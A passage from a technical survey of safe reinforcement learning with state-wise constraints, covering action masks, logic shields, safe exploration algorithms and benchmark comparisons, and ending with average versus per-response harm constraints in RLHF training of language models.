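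### What the agent learns from a corrected action

Algorithms that learn action values estimate the value of an action from its reward plus the highest value available in the next state. With masking, they must take this maximum over verified actions only. Suppose the initial estimate for coasting near the wall is 50, while the best verified action there is worth 10. If the maximum includes coasting, the algorithm uses 50 instead of 10. Because the mask prevents the agent from coasting there, the agent never gets the experience that would correct the estimate, and the error spreads to earlier states.

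With replacement and projection, the designer has to decide what to record. Suppose the policy proposes coasting and the car brakes fully instead. The training data can pair the resulting reward with coasting, optionally adding a penalty for the intervention, or with full braking. Recording full braking describes the transition correctly but is a problem for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every action in the data.

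As the previous section showed, projection can map different proposed actions to the same safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and analyses how it affects training. If training treats the projection as part of the environment, the network that predicts reward becomes flat across the unsafe proposals, so it has no gradient to lead the policy back to the safe set. If the projection is a differentiable layer of the policy, its derivative is zero perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

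Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value. For some algorithms with random policies, the training updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and in the experiments aliasing did more damage when the projection was inside the policy. A likely reason is that the derivative of the projection is exactly zero, while a learned prediction is rarely flat, so its errors can leave a useful slope.

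A penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the slope. If the car can brake at any strength, a proposal of 2 m/s² is 1.63 m/s² short of the required 3.63, so its penalty is about $2.7w$, where $w$ is the penalty weight. For a proposal of 3 m/s², the penalty falls to about $0.4w$. With suitable remedies like this one, projection inside the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment on a range of tasks.

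The penalty does not necessarily lower the best achievable reward, because a policy that directly proposes the actions the filter would have executed earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. However, a policy that must remain partly random may still stay further from the boundary than it should.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Every method used the same precomputed set of verified states.

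None of the safeguarded agents violated the constraint during or after training. The unprotected agents violated it during training on both tasks. On the pendulum, most combinations ended with nearly the same reward, so the quadrotor is more informative. The table gives the mean reward of the trained quadrotor policies for three algorithm variants, where values closer to zero are better. PPO is on-policy, while TD3 can also learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. "Replacement" here means substituting a random verified action.

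| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |

Without a safeguard, the violation rate after training was 94% for continuous PPO and 95% for TD3. Discrete PPO had no violations in its 30 test episodes even without a safeguard, and no safeguarded version earned more reward.

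On average over all five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward during training, and adding an intervention penalty improved both replacement and projection. Agents trained with the penalty also relied less on the safeguard. For discrete PPO with projection, the share of steps with an intervention fell from 46% to 2%. Recording the executed action instead worked poorly for PPO with replacement. The discrete version then needed an intervention at 82% of steps and earned a reward of −0.42.

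The ranking looks more settled in the averages than it is. Masking was the best method for TD3, the penalty made two of the six pairs in the table slightly worse, and many of the gaps are no larger than the spread between episodes. Masking was also at a disadvantage on continuous actions because it used the box approximation. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimization with no solution. Projection has worked very well on other tasks, as in the PS2-RL experiments with a vehicle and a drone.

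### Shields from temporal logic

One line of this work began in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a specification in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of events, and uses it to compute a *shield*, a program that blocks any action that could lead to a breach of the specification.

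Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Writing $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step", the rule for closing the valve is

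$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

This rule concerns a sequence of actions, so the water level alone does not determine whether an action is allowed. The shield also tracks how long the valve has been in its current position. Including that time in the state turns the rule into a state-wise constraint, much as including the remaining budget does for a total budget.

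Alshiekh and colleagues construct the shield in three steps:

1. Convert the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that detects any breach. Build a second automaton that describes every way the water level could change.
2. Combine the two into a game. The environment chooses the next observation and the controller chooses the next action. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
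3. Find the states from which the controller can avoid a breach whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can raise the level from 93 to 99 litres if nobody draws water. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, because closing it commits the tank to losing up to 3 litres. The learning agent is free to do anything else. Its task is to save heating energy, and the designer does not need to know how energy use depends on the water level.

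A shield can mask unsafe actions in advance or replace them after the agent chooses. If it replaces them, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield has to stay in place after training, because an agent that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action may keep proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its description of the environment. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the description, a safety violation could follow whatever the agent did next.

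The method suits small problems. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of constructing the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

### Pruning dead ends in hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a similar calculation to a simulated aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s and an altitude of 35 km. The hard limits cover air pressure, heating, structural load and speed, which must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15. The study divides the possible combinations of altitude, speed, flight angle and mass into about 10,000 cells. The agent has 20 actions, each pairing one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings.

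The algorithm first removes every cell in which all 20 actions break a hard limit. It then removes cells in which every action either breaks a hard limit or leads to a removed cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the delivery robot, the first pass might remove a slippery ramp from which every move ends on the stairs. The second pass would remove a corridor whose only exit is the ramp. Checking only one step ahead would let the robot enter that corridor.

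The aircraft learns in episodes of up to 400 steps, choosing only among the actions that remain. Rastgoftar shows one simulated flight in which the aircraft starts at an angle outside the preferred range, returns to the range and stays there without breaking a hard limit.

The guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the algorithm tests each action from only one representative point in a cell. Suppose one cell covers cars that are 40 to 50 m from a wall and travelling at 18 to 22 m/s. From the centre, at 45 m and 20 m/s, full braking stops the car in time. A car in the same cell at 41 m and 21 m/s needs 44.1 m to stop, so it will crash whatever it does. A sound check would have to cover every point in the cell. The training procedure includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the mask prevented every violation.

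### The cost of an exact mask

Engineers often assume that a safeguard costs performance. A mask that removes exactly the actions that could lead out of the feasible set has no such cost, compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the agent starts in a feasible state:

1. Take any policy that satisfies the state-wise constraint. Every state it can reach is feasible, because the policy itself keeps the constraint satisfied from there.
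2. Each action this policy might take therefore leads only to feasible states, so the mask leaves all of them available.
3. The policy is unchanged by the mask and earns the same reward as before.
4. Conversely, any policy that uses only the permitted actions stays in the feasible set and satisfies the constraint.

The mask therefore allows exactly the policies that satisfy the constraint, so it does not lower the best reward achievable under that constraint. For the delivery robot with a limit of 1 on the cost of each step, an exact mask removes only Route C. Taking Route B instead loses 8 units of reward, but any method that satisfies the constraint loses them too.

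*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for filters that correct actions after the agent proposes them. If a policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, the actions executed after filtering earn a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The filtered environment is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary MDPs also converges there. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, bounded rewards, an environment that does not change over time and a start inside the feasible set. It covers the final reward but not the speed of learning.

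The experiments used a simulated car with more than 40 sensor inputs, too many for an exact filter. One approximate filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A second filter relied on a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered agent. Agents trained with either filter ended with at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. On a task that rewarded fast circling inside a walled square, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car lost less time to crashes.

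### The cost of an over-cautious mask

The second step of the argument fails if the mask also removes some safe actions, because the best safe policy may use one of them. For example, a mask that treats every contact with a hedge as unsafe leaves the delivery robot only Route A, and its reward drops from 12 to 10.

A mask that is too conservative can make the task impossible. Suppose the robot is 60 cm wide and has to pass through a gate 100 cm wide. If the mask allows for a steering error of 19 cm on each side, the robot needs 98 cm and can get through. If it allows for 21 cm, the robot needs 102 cm, so no action that enters the gate is verified as safe and the robot never makes a delivery. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. More training cannot fix this, because the agent can't try the actions that the mask removes. This is why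 Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive valid filter available.

### When the model behind the mask is wrong

Like a barrier filter, a mask guarantees safety only if its model is right. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) accept this limitation for safety filters in general in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. If water can enter the tank at 2.5 litres per second instead of the assumed 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 7.5 litres and cause an overflow, even though the shield works exactly as its designers proved it would. Faulty sensors can also defeat a mask, so Krasowski and colleagues want proof that sensor errors, too, stay within known bounds.

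The objection is correct, but the model need not be exact. It must include everything that could happen, and it can safely overestimate what is possible. A designer who is unsure of the inflow can assume up to 3 litres per second. The shield then blocks opening above 90 litres instead of 93, and it remains valid for any smaller inflow. The model can also omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's heating costs. Engineers can check the model against recordings of the real system, although recordings cannot rule out behaviour that has not yet occurred. Some designs also detect during operation when the real system departs from the model.

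A simple safeguard can work even with a controller that nobody can verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe an American F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is action replacement with a fixed recovery manoeuvre. It required a model of the aircraft but not of the pilot, though one rescue does not establish how often such a system fails.

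Wider error bounds make the guarantee more credible but also make the mask more cautious, so uncertainty about the model reduces reward. If the bounds have to be so wide that the mask blocks every useful action, the designer needs better information about the system or a weaker constraint. Engineers often weaken the constraint by excluding harm that the agent could not have prevented, so that a stationary robot counts as safe even if somebody runs into it.

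## Learning to satisfy state-wise constraints when the dynamics are unknown

Masks and barrier filters need a model that covers everything that could happen. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such model, and learning about the stairs by trial and error would mean falling down them. If it must never violate the constraint, even in its first episode, it needs enough information to choose safe actions before it has any experience. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) specify this information for one class of problems in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. Given that information, their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, learns a good policy while staying safe with high probability.

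Earlier theory often assumed that only actions, not states, could be unsafe. The agent can then judge each step separately, because a safe action never leads to a state with no safe actions. When states can be unsafe too, the agent must also consider where each action leads.

### What the agent must know in advance

Each episode has $H$ steps and begins in the same state. A transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$ has a cost $c(s,a,s')$ between 0 and 1, which must never exceed the limit $w$. The agent knows the reward function but not the cost function or the transition probabilities. After each transition it receives a noisy measurement of the cost.

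Shi and colleagues give the agent two further pieces of information. The first is a *seed safe subgraph*, which consists of a safe policy, all the states that the policy can reach, and the exact cost of one transition at each step. For the delivery robot, this could be Route A. The second is the set $N(s,a)$ of every state that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, without the probabilities. The robot must know that Route C can end at the bottom of the stairs, but it doesn't need to know that this happens on 1% of trips.

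Without a seed, no algorithm can guarantee safety in the first episode. Suppose the robot starts at a junction where it must take one of two corridors, one of which leads straight onto the stairs. The dangerous corridor is on the left in some buildings and on the right in others, but the junction looks the same. If an algorithm sends the robot left with probability $q$, the robot falls with probability $q$ in the first kind of building and $1-q$ in the second. For any $q$, at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more.

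An agent that does not know the sets $N(s,a)$ can make two kinds of mistake. If it overlooks an unsafe successor, it may take the action and end up there. If it wrongly includes an unsafe successor, it avoids a harmless action forever. Suppose a harmless new route earns 15, but the robot cannot rule out that it ends on the stairs. Staying on Route A then loses 5 units of reward per trip, or 5,000 over 1,000 trips. The robot would have to risk a fall to find out whether the new route is safe. Even 100 trips without a fall would not prove it, since the robot would also complete 100 trips on Route C without a fall about 37% of the time.

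If every policy eventually reaches every state, and some states are unsafe, the agent can't avoid violations however much information it has. If every policy has at least a 0.1% chance of a violation in each episode, the chance of completing 10,000 episodes without one is below 0.005%. Many learning guarantees rely on a property of this kind, *ergodicity*, and Shi and colleagues reject a popular linear model because it has this property. An agent can stay safe in a building with dangerous stairs only if some policy can avoid them permanently.

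### Building the safe set backwards

LSVI-NEW describes each transition by $n$ known features, such as the robot's speed and its closeness to an edge. The transition probability and the cost are each a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. This lets the agent learn about actions it has not tried, because cost measurements at a safe distance from the edge help predict the cost closer to it.

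Before each episode, the agent calculates a cautious estimate $\hat c(s,a,s')$, equal to its best estimate of the cost plus an allowance for uncertainty. It then works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it keeps action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\max_{s' \in N(s,a)} \hat c(s,a,s') \le w \qquad \text{and} \qquad N(s,a) \subseteq S_{h+1},$$

where $S_{h+1}$ contains the states that it has already judged safe at the next step. If a state has no actions left, the agent excludes it from $S_h$, which may in turn rule out actions at step $h-1$.

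This resembles the pruning of dead ends in the hypersonic flight study, except that the costs are estimated and the safe set can grow as the estimates improve. With a limit of 0.5, the agent rejects a transition with an estimated cost of 0.4 and an allowance of 0.2, because their sum exceeds the limit. It accepts the transition once more data reduce the allowance to 0.1.

An agent that takes only familiar actions may never collect the data that would show that better actions are safe. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses to the estimated value of permitted actions. The bonuses are larger when the cost of the next transition is uncertain, or when the action leads towards uncertain parts of the episode. Another bonus reflects uncertainty at the first step, because the first action affects which states the agent can reach later.

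The agent must also be able to approach a risky option gradually. Shi and colleagues assume that it can choose an action whose features are any blend of the known safe action's features and another action's, a condition called *star convexity*. A robot that can drive at any distance from the edge can move closer in small steps, but one that must choose between Route A and Route C cannot. They also assume that small changes in the features only slightly affect rewards and later transitions.

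### The price of safe exploration

For any chosen probability $p$, LSVI-NEW satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode with probability at least $1-p$. The guarantee is probabilistic because noisy measurements can make the cost estimates inaccurate.

Safety also slows learning. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and again with high probability, the regret after $K$ episodes, measured against the best safe policy, is at most

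$$\frac{n^{3/2} H^3 \sqrt{K}}{\Delta_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = w - c_0 - v.$$

Here $c_0$ is the highest of the known seed costs, and $v$ bounds how much the cost can differ between possible successors of the same action. The margin $\Delta_c$ plays a similar role to the Slater constant in problems with expected budgets. Since the bound grows with $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero. The corresponding bound without a constraint is $nH^2\sqrt K$.

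Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the regret can never exceed $HK$. With $n = 10$ features, $H = 5$ steps and a margin of 0.2, the theorem's bound is tighter than this trivial limit only after about 16 million episodes, even ignoring the omitted factors.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no safe algorithm can guarantee a regret below

$$\max\left\{\frac{nH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt 2},\ \frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}$$

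in every problem, provided that $K$ is large enough. Halving the margin quadruples the second term, so a small margin unavoidably makes learning harder. But that term does not grow with $K$, so the result leaves open whether $\sqrt K$ has to be divided by $\Delta_c$, as it is in the upper bound.

The regret bound does not apply to the staircase, because the variation $v$ depends on every action in the problem, including ones the agent will never choose. If we rescale the costs so that a fall costs 1, Route C can lead to a cost of 0 or 1, so $v$ is at least 1 and the margin is negative. The safety guarantee still applies because it does not depend on the margin, but the designer would have to remove Route C in advance to get a meaningful regret bound.

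### A separate price for each state

A robot that navigates by camera rarely has a complete list of the states that could follow each action. Many practical methods therefore aim only for a safe final policy and don't guarantee safety in the first episode. They let the agent violate the constraint during training, usually in simulation, and learn the constraint from those violations.

One approach uses a *multiplier network*, like the one in RCRL, to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state $s$. A single multiplier can make a robot too cautious on an open floor and too careless beside the stairs. Multiplier networks tend to oscillate, because raising the multiplier in one state also changes it in similar states. A correction beside the stairs can spread to safe parts of the floor, and later training can overwrite multipliers that the robot still needs.

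Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make two changes to stabilize training. Let $F(s)$ be the expected discounted number of violations from state $s$ onwards. The policy pays a penalty with an extra quadratic term,

$$\lambda(s)\,F(s) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,F(s)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is a positive weight. The network then learns to predict the target price $\max\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\}$, instead of following the usual gradient. With $\lambda = 2$, $\rho = 5$ and $F = 0.4$, the target is 4. The slope of the policy's penalty is also $2 + 5 \times 0.4 = 4$, so the policy faces the higher price immediately, before the network has learned it.

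Zhang and colleagues prove that the Lagrange multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks are exact, the reward is concave in the policy, and $F$ is convex in it. Neural network policies do not generally meet these conditions.

The experiments also relax the constraint from $F(s) \le 0$ to $F(s) \le 0.1$ to avoid excessive caution. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a robot with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step would meet this limit in every state. Over 1,000 steps, it would violate the original constraint in about 63% of episodes.

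The experiments compared the method, SAC-ALaM, with seven baselines on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Simulated robots had to avoid obstacles, press buttons, circle inside a boundary or obey a speed limit. The baselines included Lagrangian methods with one multiplier, a PID version and an earlier multiplier network. All the Lagrangian methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, which makes their multipliers easier to compare. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and it oscillated less than the earlier network. It also learned to raise the multiplier around obstacles as the robot sped up and needed longer to brake.

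Zhang and colleagues present these results as learning curves and normalized scores, without a table of rewards and violations. They normalize each task's costs between the lowest and highest observed, so a normalized cost of zero marks the lowest observed cost, and there may still have been violations.

### Limiting the largest cost

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) constrains the largest cost in an episode. Its method, ASCPO, adds the largest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and counts only the increase in this maximum at each step, $\max\{0,\ c_t - M_t\}$. If the costs are 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5, the increases are 1, 0, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5. Because the maximum is now a sum, the agent can predict it with methods like those behind CPO.

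An earlier version limited only the average of this maximum, which can hide a rare disaster. ASCPO also includes its variance:

$$E + kV \le w,$$

where $E$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the largest cost over episodes, and $k$ sets the strictness. The largest cost then stays within $w$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(k^2\psi + 1)$, where $\psi$ is the smallest variance of any policy.

With $w = 1$ and any positive $k$, Route B passes and Route C fails because of its variance, as under Canary's condition. If the robot mixes Routes A and C, it can still go past the stairs on about 1% of trips at $k = 1$, and it falls on one trip in 10,000. Routes A and B have no variance, so $\psi = 0$ and the stated probability is also zero for this robot.

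A more serious problem is that the published proof does not establish the guarantee. It starts with discounted costs and extends the result to undiscounted ones by letting $\gamma$ approach 1. One term contains $(\gamma - \gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows without limit when there are at least two steps, but the undiscounted bound replaces it with a finite negative quantity. A different bound might establish the guarantee. The case for ASCPO rests on its experiments with simulated robot locomotion, where Zhao and colleagues report high rewards and fewer violations than existing methods.

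### SB-TRPO against budgets of zero

Wagner and colleagues provide the most direct test of expected-budget methods with a budget of zero. They compared SB-TRPO with ten such methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, training each method five times for 20 million steps per run. The practical version of SB-TRPO blends the best step for reward with the best step for safety, and they required the blended step to achieve 75% of the safety step's cost reduction.

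The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO and with a Lagrangian method that also uses a trust region. Each entry gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the mean reward and the mean cost per episode.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Lagrangian (TRPO-Lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%; 7.5; 0.28 | 99%; 0.96; 0.98 | 81%; 13; 18 |
| Point Push | 79%; 0.43; 8.0 | 77%; −1.6; 5.8 | 78%; −0.65; 9.3 |
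| Car Push | 71%; 0.53; 14 | 93%; −1.4; 4.2 | 89%; −0.21; 6.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%; 2.4; 18 | 86%; −1.5; 9.3 | 79%; 0.11; 17 |
| Car Goal | 66%; 2.1; 18 | 82%; −0.89; 13 | 75%; 0.29; 16 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%; 860; 0.0003 | 100%; 880; 0 | 60%; 160; 2.1 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%; 49; 0.87 | 99%; −3.8; 0.016 | 33%; 21; 6.3 |

On the four Push and Goal tasks, SB-TRPO earned the most reward of the three methods but violated the constraint in 21–34% of episodes. CPO had a lower mean cost on all four, but its rewards were negative. On Hopper Velocity, CPO incurred no cost and earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO, so a zero budget can produce a policy that is both safe and useful, at least on an easier task.

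Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of the updates on Car Circle to explain CPO's low rewards. Most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, a sign that CPO spent much of its training only reducing cost. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60–70° to that direction, so they also improved the reward.

### Safe Score Matching

A dangerous situation can have several separate safe options. A drone approaching a pillar can pass on the left or the right, but many learning algorithms sample actions from a bell curve centered on one preferred action. A bell curve wide enough to include both turns also includes flying straight into the pillar.

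*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Such a policy can learn two separate routes without favouring the space between them. A second network estimates the worst future violation after each action. Training steers the policy towards high reward among the actions that appear to avoid violations or, if there are none, towards actions with a smaller worst violation.

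The method, SSM, depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the estimate's error never exceeded $\varepsilon$, the designer could accept only actions with an estimated worst violation of $-\varepsilon$ or less, and every accepted action would be safe. But Li and colleagues don't have such a bound for the trained network and use a threshold of zero, so they evaluate safety by experiment.

SSM was first tested on two simulated quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16 that had to hold a low altitude. The baselines were CAL, a Lagrangian method with an expected-cost budget, and three reachability methods: RAC (from the RCRL paper), RESPO and, on the F-16 task only, EFPPO. Each method predicted which starting states were safe, and simulated runs checked the predictions. SSM's predictions of safety were the most reliable on the F-16 task and the more complex quadrotor task. On the simpler quadrotor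 task, RESPO's predictions were more reliable than SSM's, and it classified more states as safe. CAL misclassified more unsafe states as safe than any other method on all three tasks.

Li and colleagues also trained policies for two robots with speed limits, and included ALGD, a method that combines a diffusion policy with an expected-cost budget. The table gives the mean reward and the mean number of steps per episode in which the robot exceeded its speed limit, across five training runs.

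| Method | Aim during training | Swimmer: reward; violations | HalfCheetah: reward; violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | No violations | 45; 0.5 | 2,754; 0.0 |
| RESPO | No violations | 37; 8.4 | 2,323; 8.4 |
| RAC | No violations | 75; 14.5 | 5,014; 391.7 |
| CAL | Expected budget of 25 | 31; 27.9 | 2,631; 28.3 |
| ALGD | Expected budget of 25 | 49; 6.5 | 2,695; 42.0 |

SSM had the fewest violations on both tasks. Its HalfCheetah result rounds to zero, but the spread of 0.1 between runs shows that some violations remained. RAC was also designed to prevent all violations, yet in two of its five HalfCheetah runs the robot broke the limit at almost every step. A state-wise objective therefore does not ensure that training finds a safe policy.

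### Whether the comparisons are fair

The speed-limit experiments allowed CAL and ALGD to exceed the limit for an average of 25 steps per episode, so the results do not show how expected-budget methods perform when the budget is near zero. On Swimmer, ALGD's 6.5 violations were well within its budget. SSM's policy was safer, with fewer violations, but this does not show that ALGD would have failed with a budget of zero.

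In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a diffusion policy and a Gaussian policy with the same expected-cost objective, and the diffusion policy earned more reward at a lower cost. Some of SSM's advantage over CAL, RAC and RESPO may therefore come from its more flexible policy rather than its treatment of the constraint.

Wagner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every baseline a budget of zero. But they kept a software library's default settings, and tuning these for a zero budget might have improved the baselines. Raising the budget to 15 made the baselines much less safe on the easier tasks without increasing their rewards much. On the harder tasks, it increased their rewards modestly but also made them less safe.

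The choice of metric also affects the result. SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 on Point Goal comes from the 32% of episodes with a violation, whose costs average about 56, but the mean alone would not show this. Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which averages the reward over all episodes but counts any episode with a violation as zero. A violation can therefore improve this score when rewards are negative. On Point Goal, CPO's mean reward was −1.5 but its safe reward was −1.3.

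In these experiments, CPO with a zero budget sometimes achieved very high safety but usually earned little reward. On the harder navigation tasks, no method came close to eliminating violations, including SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues designed for that purpose.

### Zero observed violations

CPO finished its test on Hopper Velocity without a violation. SSM did the same on the more complex quadrotor task when it compared 32 candidate actions instead of 8 to judge whether a state was safe, although its tracking became less accurate. Neither result proves that the policy is safe.

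Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent test episodes without a violation. The 95% upper limit on its violation probability $q$ is the value at which such a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad q \approx 0.3\%.$$

At that rate, a fleet of robots making 1,000 trips a day would have about three violations a day. Reducing the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation. The calculation applies only to the tested policy and to conditions like those in the test.

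A designer who plans to retrain the robot also needs to know how reliably training produces a safe policy. If five independent training runs all produce safe policies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next run produces an unsafe one is still about 45%. RAC's HalfCheetah results show that runs of the same algorithm can differ this much.

A proof such as the one for LSVI-NEW covers every episode, including those during training, but only if its assumptions about the environment hold. Testing needs fewer assumptions but cannot rule out rare violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards during deployment.

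## Average and per-response constraints in training language models

A language model that helps with every request will help with harmful ones too, so several training methods treat helpfulness as the reward and harm as a cost with a limit. Writing a response is a Markov decision process in which the prompt is the starting state and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The cost is usually assigned only once, when the response is complete, so a limit on a response's total cost is equivalent to a limit on the cost of each step. Developers still have to choose whether the limit applies to the average cost across responses or to the cost of every response.

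### Safe RLHF

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly while staying close to its original behaviour. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a constraint on harm. Its annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$.

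Unlike the delivery robot's costs, these costs can be negative. The cost model classifies a response as harmful if its cost is positive and harmless if its cost is negative. Under the model, $1/(1+e^{-C})$ is the probability that a response with cost $C$ is more harmful than an imaginary one with cost 0. A cost of 5 therefore corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, and a cost of −10 to about 0.005%.

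Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the model may give.}$$

They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average over prompts and responses:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $d$ is a safety margin, not a budget, so the designer can raise it to make the limit stricter. Lagrangian training adjusts the weight on cost.

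Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round, they also searched for new prompts that still produced harmful responses. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Training with a fixed weight on cost gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness at all seven weights tested. A limit on average cost can thus greatly reduce harmful responses without eliminating them.

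### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that a limit on average cost lets safe responses make up for unsafe ones, an effect they call *safety compensation*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

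Negative costs make this offsetting possible. A limit of zero rules out every violation when costs are never negative, but with negative costs it can permit frequent harm. If harmless responses cost $-m$ and harmful ones cost $K$, the average stays at or below zero as long as the harmful share is at most

$$\frac{m}{m+K}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $K = 5$, two thirds of the responses can be harmful. Similarly, if the delivery robot's Route A had a cost of −1 instead of zero, a limit of zero would let the robot pass the stairs on half its trips.

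This differs from using a budget on one rare disaster, because the cap from Markov's inequality does not apply when costs can be negative. A model can also offset harmful responses by further lowering the costs of harmless ones. Reducing a cost from −5 to −10 lowers the estimated probability of harm only from 0.7% to 0.005%, but it doubles the amount of harm that can be offset elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues tested an average-cost constraint on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the constraint did not make the model safer. Because the constraint was already satisfied, the algorithm could optimize for helpfulness without reducing harm.

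### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only positive costs. Leaving out the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, RePO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(0, C(x,y))\big].$$

The two responses in the example now count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and the violation is visible. The average is zero only if no response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to the one with the per-response constraint when $\lambda$ may grow without limit.

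After each batch, RePO raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average positive cost and never lowers it. Safe responses are used only to train helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur the penalty. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses from the model that had produced them nearly half the time. However, the practical algorithm caps $\lambda$ to keep training under control, which removes the guarantee, as a finite penalty does in Sauté RL.

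Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. They started from Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B. The second, third and fourth columns of the table are based on the cost and reward models from training. The last column is based on GPT-4's judgments of responses to mostly different prompts.

| Starting model and method | Safe responses, by cost model | Average cost | Change in average reward | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
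|---|---|---|---|---|
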